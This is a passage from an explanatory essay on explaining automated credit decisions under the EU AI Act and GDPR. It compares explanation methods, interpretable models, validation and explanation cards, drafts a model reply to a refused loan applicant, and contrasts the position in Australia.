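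The entries for Article 86 mostly make sense. The applicant is entitled only to the "main elements" of the decision, so a short explanation should be enough. An explanation that names the wrong factors is hardly "meaningful". Stability is harder to justify, because none of these articles mentions stable explanations. It can also conflict with faithfulness when the model treats similar applicants very differently.

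### How the scoring works

The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on the first seven properties in the table. A formula converts the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each duty:

1. Exclude any method with the wrong scope or timing. For example, a tool that explains only single outputs gets no score for Article 11.
2. Average the ratings within three groups: faithfulness (the first three properties), robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation) and complexity (shortness or detail). Required properties count fully, preferable ones three quarters and partly required ones half.
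3. Average the groups that the duty involves, giving each the same weight.

For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for shortness, which average 0.80. It has the highest score for every duty:

| Duty | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Article 11 | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |
| Articles 13–14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |

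RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules that imitates the model. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the model's average output varies as one input changes. Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "low income and two missed payments", that almost always leads to the same output.

Applying the formula to the published ratings also gives a score of 0.67 to DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactual explanations. This ties it with RuleSHAP for Article 86, although the published top three omits DiCE. The result matters because a counterfactual is the only kind of explanation that the Court of Justice specifically suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

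### What the scores are worth

These scores are based on expert opinion, though their two decimal places make them look like measurements. The researchers had ChatGPT propose the first ratings, then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. They say the ratings are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, and that a high score does not prove compliance.

Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but the paper reports no similar test of the ratings, which matter more. SHAP is rated 5 out of 5 both for naming only factors that mattered and for leaving none out. If both ratings fell to 3, its score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

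Those full marks for SHAP are hard to defend, although it may still be the best of the ten methods. The marks are based on exact calculation, but even exact SHAP values depend on the chosen baseline and can be uninformative about complex models.

Averaging also lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on a required one. Anchors scores only 1 out of 5 for stability, which is required, but ranks second for Article 86 because it scores 5 for shortness. A bank could not excuse an unreliable reason by keeping the letter short. A minimum score for each required property would suit a legal duty better.

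The study also leaves out readable models that make the predictions themselves. They would probably do well on faithfulness, since the model is its own explanation.

### Use only readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the people who receive it cannot tell whether it is wrong for them.

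An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, which may use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model built to explain the first could match many of its predictions using race, and wrongly indicate that the software predicts an arrest because the person is black. In lending, the opposite mistake would benefit the bank more, for example if an explanation attributed a refusal to an applicant's debts when the model had used her postcode.

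This is a strong argument against methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one, but a weaker one against counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan without the two missed phone bills" leaves out most of the model, but it can be exactly true. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes another reply, which is that scientists explain real gases with the ideal gas law even though it simplifies them. But scientists know roughly when the gas law fails, and a loan applicant doesn't know when her explanation does.

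Rudin considers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

The main evidence comes from COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the answers, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

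#### Objections

Rudin accepts that companies would lose income if they could not sell secret models, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. That could work for courts but seems unlikely to work in lending, where banks compete partly on how well they predict defaults. Readable models can also take more expert time to build. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this time costs less than a flawed model. That seems right for a bank that scores thousands of people, but it may not persuade a small supplier.

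The accuracy objection is more serious, because the best opaque models are slightly more accurate on many datasets. The ban would apply only where a readable model did equally well, so a supplier could avoid it by showing a tiny improvement. The reporting rule doesn't have this problem, because banks and authorities could see the improvement and decide whether it justified using a model nobody can read. The rule would also fit easily into EU law, because Annex IV already appears to require suppliers to record this trade-off in the technical file, and a harmonised standard could require the figures.

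### Test the model instead of explaining it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also distrust explanations of opaque models, but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models rigorously instead, including on data from outside the place that developed them, and caution against requiring explainability for models used in clinics.

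Supporters of this view often compare AI to drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

The critics object to heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced a model. The colours show which areas mattered but not what in them mattered, so doctors may assume it was whatever they expected to see. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this problem mainly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. If an explanation of a prediction from health records picks out blood glucose, a doctor knows what that is and can judge whether its influence makes sense. Credit data are similar, since a loan officer knows what a missed payment is.

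Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers need not choose between validating a model and explaining it. An explanation may even show that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial.

Holm raises a different objection, using an example from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor has grounds to believe the recommendation is sound because the system has been validated. But the patient has to weigh it against her own values, and neither she nor her doctor knows why the system recommended this treatment over a less drastic one.

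The comparison with drugs is even weaker in lending, because a drug trial tests whether the drug helps the patient, while a credit model can work very well for the bank and still misjudge our applicant.

Validation is still the best evidence for much of what Articles 13 and 14 require, including error rates, weaknesses and changes over time. It can also reveal discrimination that no single refusal letter would show, because it compares large groups of applicants. But it cannot satisfy Article 86, because an accuracy figure does not explain the decision in one person's case.

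### Say how far an explanation extends

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* keeps post-hoc explanations but makes whoever issues them state what the recipient may conclude. The issuer tests the model on cases near the applicant's, then puts the findings into plain language on a card. The paper's loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records from the days of the Deutschmark. The card tells an applicant without savings that she would get the loan if she had 100 marks in a savings account. It adds that:

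- more than 100 marks would also be enough, as long as she does not open a checking account
- her housing and any other loans make no difference
- a new job or a change in the number of people she supports could alter the result
- the same reason and the same advice apply to similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks

The condition about the checking account is odd, since few people would expect to be refused a loan for opening one. An ordinary counterfactual would not have shown it. The applicant learns about it from the card and so has something specific to challenge.

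The paper proves that these additions can make a counterfactual informative even with a complex model, provided it holds throughout a region around either the applicant or the suggested alternative. If it holds in neither region, it is uninformative. The region may be tiny, but the card would also show that.

A card for SHAP is more technical. The paper's example, for doctors, adds two lines to a plot of SHAP values for age. The lines show the range of changes in the predicted risk when the researchers vary only age. If the lines are far apart, a doctor should not treat the plot as showing the effect of getting older.

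#### Can banks produce useful cards?

The researchers have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and leave user studies to future work. A card is also longer than the explanation it accompanies, so a hurried applicant may read only the first paragraph.

The decision tree in the example creates a further difficulty. If a single tree is simple enough to publish, the bank may not need a card at all. With several hundred trees, the bank might find only a very small region in which its advice holds, or have to rely on samples that guarantee nothing about the cases in between. According to the paper, a card is still successful if it warns people not to rely on an explanation. A warning is better than a misleading explanation, but the applicant would still have no useful advice.

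A card also describes the model only as it was when the bank made the card. If the bank retrains the model while the applicant is saving, the advice may no longer hold. The card should therefore carry a date, and the bank could promise to honour the advice for a few months.

Software can produce the cards automatically by filling in a template with the test results. The supplier could build this function and describe it in the instructions for use under Article 13. The bank could then use the cards when it answers applicants under Article 86.

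### Explain the whole decision

SHAP values, rules and cards all describe the model. Article 86 also covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and no explanation method can supply those. Only the bank knows why it set the cut-off at 580, what the loan officer saw and whether the officer was free to approve the loan anyway. The cut-off is especially important because it depends on how much risk the bank will accept, which the model doesn't determine.

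COMPAS shows that explaining a score may not explain the decision based on it. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not depend on the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not realise this. A defendant who received a perfect explanation of the score would still not know whether the judge had considered how serious the offence was.

A loan officer's account may be no more faithful to the real reasons for a decision than a model's. An officer who accepted the score after a minute with the file might sincerely write that nothing in the file justified an exception. The bank can reduce this risk by having officers record their reasons when they decide, before anyone complains. It can also compare those reasons with how long the officer spent on the file and how often the officer overrules the software.

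A bank could also describe its human review at length to distract from a model it cannot explain. The applicant can spot this more easily if the reply distinguishes statements about the software from those about the officer.

### A reply to the refused applicant

In our kitchen loan example, the applicant scored 540, below the cut-off of 580. Suppose the bank kept her data and the version of the model that scored her. It runs the model again with the two missed phone bills changed to paid, and the score rises to 590. Setting her credit card debt to zero instead raises it to 565. The bank could then send her this reply:

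| Text of the reply | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Our scoring software assessed your application on 3 March, and I then decided to refuse it." | The bank's records |
| "The software compares your income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers. The attached list shows all the information it used about you." | The model, through its log and the supplier's instructions |
| "It gave you a score of 540. We normally lend only to people who score at least 580." | The model for the score, and the bank's lending policy for the cut-off |
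| "If you had paid last year's two missed phone bills on time, you would have scored 590. Having no credit card debt would have raised your score only to 565." | The explanation method, here two counterfactuals |
| "These figures assume that everything else stays the same. They may change if your circumstances or our software change." | The explanation method, as on an explanation card |
| "I could have approved the loan despite the score, but I found nothing in your file to suggest that the score was wrong." | The loan officer |
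| "If the phone company made a mistake, please send me its confirmation, and a colleague will reconsider your application." | The loan officer |

The bank can write the sentences about phone bills and credit card debt even if the supplier's software has no explanation function. It only needs to submit altered applications without creating real ones, so it should make sure its contract allows this.

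The counterfactuals show that paying the phone bills would have been enough to reverse the refusal and that clearing the credit card would not. They don't rule out other changes, and a higher income might also have been enough, so the reply does not call the phone bills "the main reason" for the refusal.

#### Does it meet the Court's standard?

The Court of Justice requires companies to describe the procedure and principles they "actually applied", in a form that people can understand. This standard applies directly if the score practically decided the refusal. The reply is easy to understand because it is short and contains no formula. Its two counterfactuals also follow the Court's suggestion to show how different data would have changed the result.

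The attached list is essential because the applicant must be able to see which of her data the bank used, and "payment history" alone would not tell her that phone bills counted. If the model used her postcode, the list has to include it, even if the bank would prefer not to disclose it.

The description of the model's principles is the weakest part, because nearly every credit model compares applicants with past borrowers. The bank should probably also explain how the main inputs generally affect the score, for example that recent missed payments lower it more than old ones. The supplier's instructions should contain this information.

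Whether the reply is true depends on the bank's records. An authority could check the score and the counterfactuals by running the same version of the model on the same data. The officer's statement, "I could have approved the loan", is harder to verify. If the bank's officers had not approved anyone with a score below 580 for a year, the statement would be misleading, and a court would probably treat the refusal as solely automated.

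Under the narrow reading of Article 86, the bank could leave out the list and the counterfactuals. BEUC wants explanations to include the specific data used and how they led to the result, so on its reading the bank should include both. Even the full reply would not help people discover biased training data, which BEUC also wants explanations to do.

### The same applicant in Australia

If the applicant lived in Australia, no general law would require the bank to send her this letter. She could get parts of it from other sources, and the 2024 guardrails would have added more:

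| Part of the reply | Australia, December 2026 | With the mandatory guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Software helped make the decision | A general statement in the bank's privacy policy, required from 10 December | Probably a notice to her under guardrail 6 |
| The information it used about her | The kinds of information in the privacy policy, and her own data on request, with exceptions | Possibly more under guardrail 7, if she needed it to challenge the refusal |
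| Her score and the cut-off | Possibly the score on request, but the bank could claim an exception for commercially sensitive decisions | Arguably both, under guardrail 7 |
| The effect of the missed phone bills | No right to this | Arguably, under guardrail 7 |
| What the loan officer did | No right to this | Arguably, under guardrail 7 |
| A way to have the decision reconsidered | The right to correct wrong data, but no general right to a new decision | An internal complaints process with someone responsible for human intervention |

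Australia's credit reporting rules may be enough for this applicant. If the phone company wrongly listed a default, she can have it corrected and apply again without anyone explaining the model.

These rules work here because the problem is a mistake in her data. If the data were correct but the model had lowered her score because of her postcode, she could not learn this from her credit report or the bank's privacy policy. She would be better off if a federal agency had refused her a grant, because she could usually demand a written statement of reasons.

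In the EU, an applicant could already use the GDPR to seek an explanation if a score practically decided her refusal. Otherwise, she might have to wait until Article 86 of the AI Act applies. The difference between the EU and Australia is therefore smaller today than it will be then.

The guardrails would have narrowed that difference, though perhaps not by much. Because guardrail 7 did not mention reasons, a bank could have argued that a letter with her score, the cut-off and a phone number for complaints was enough.
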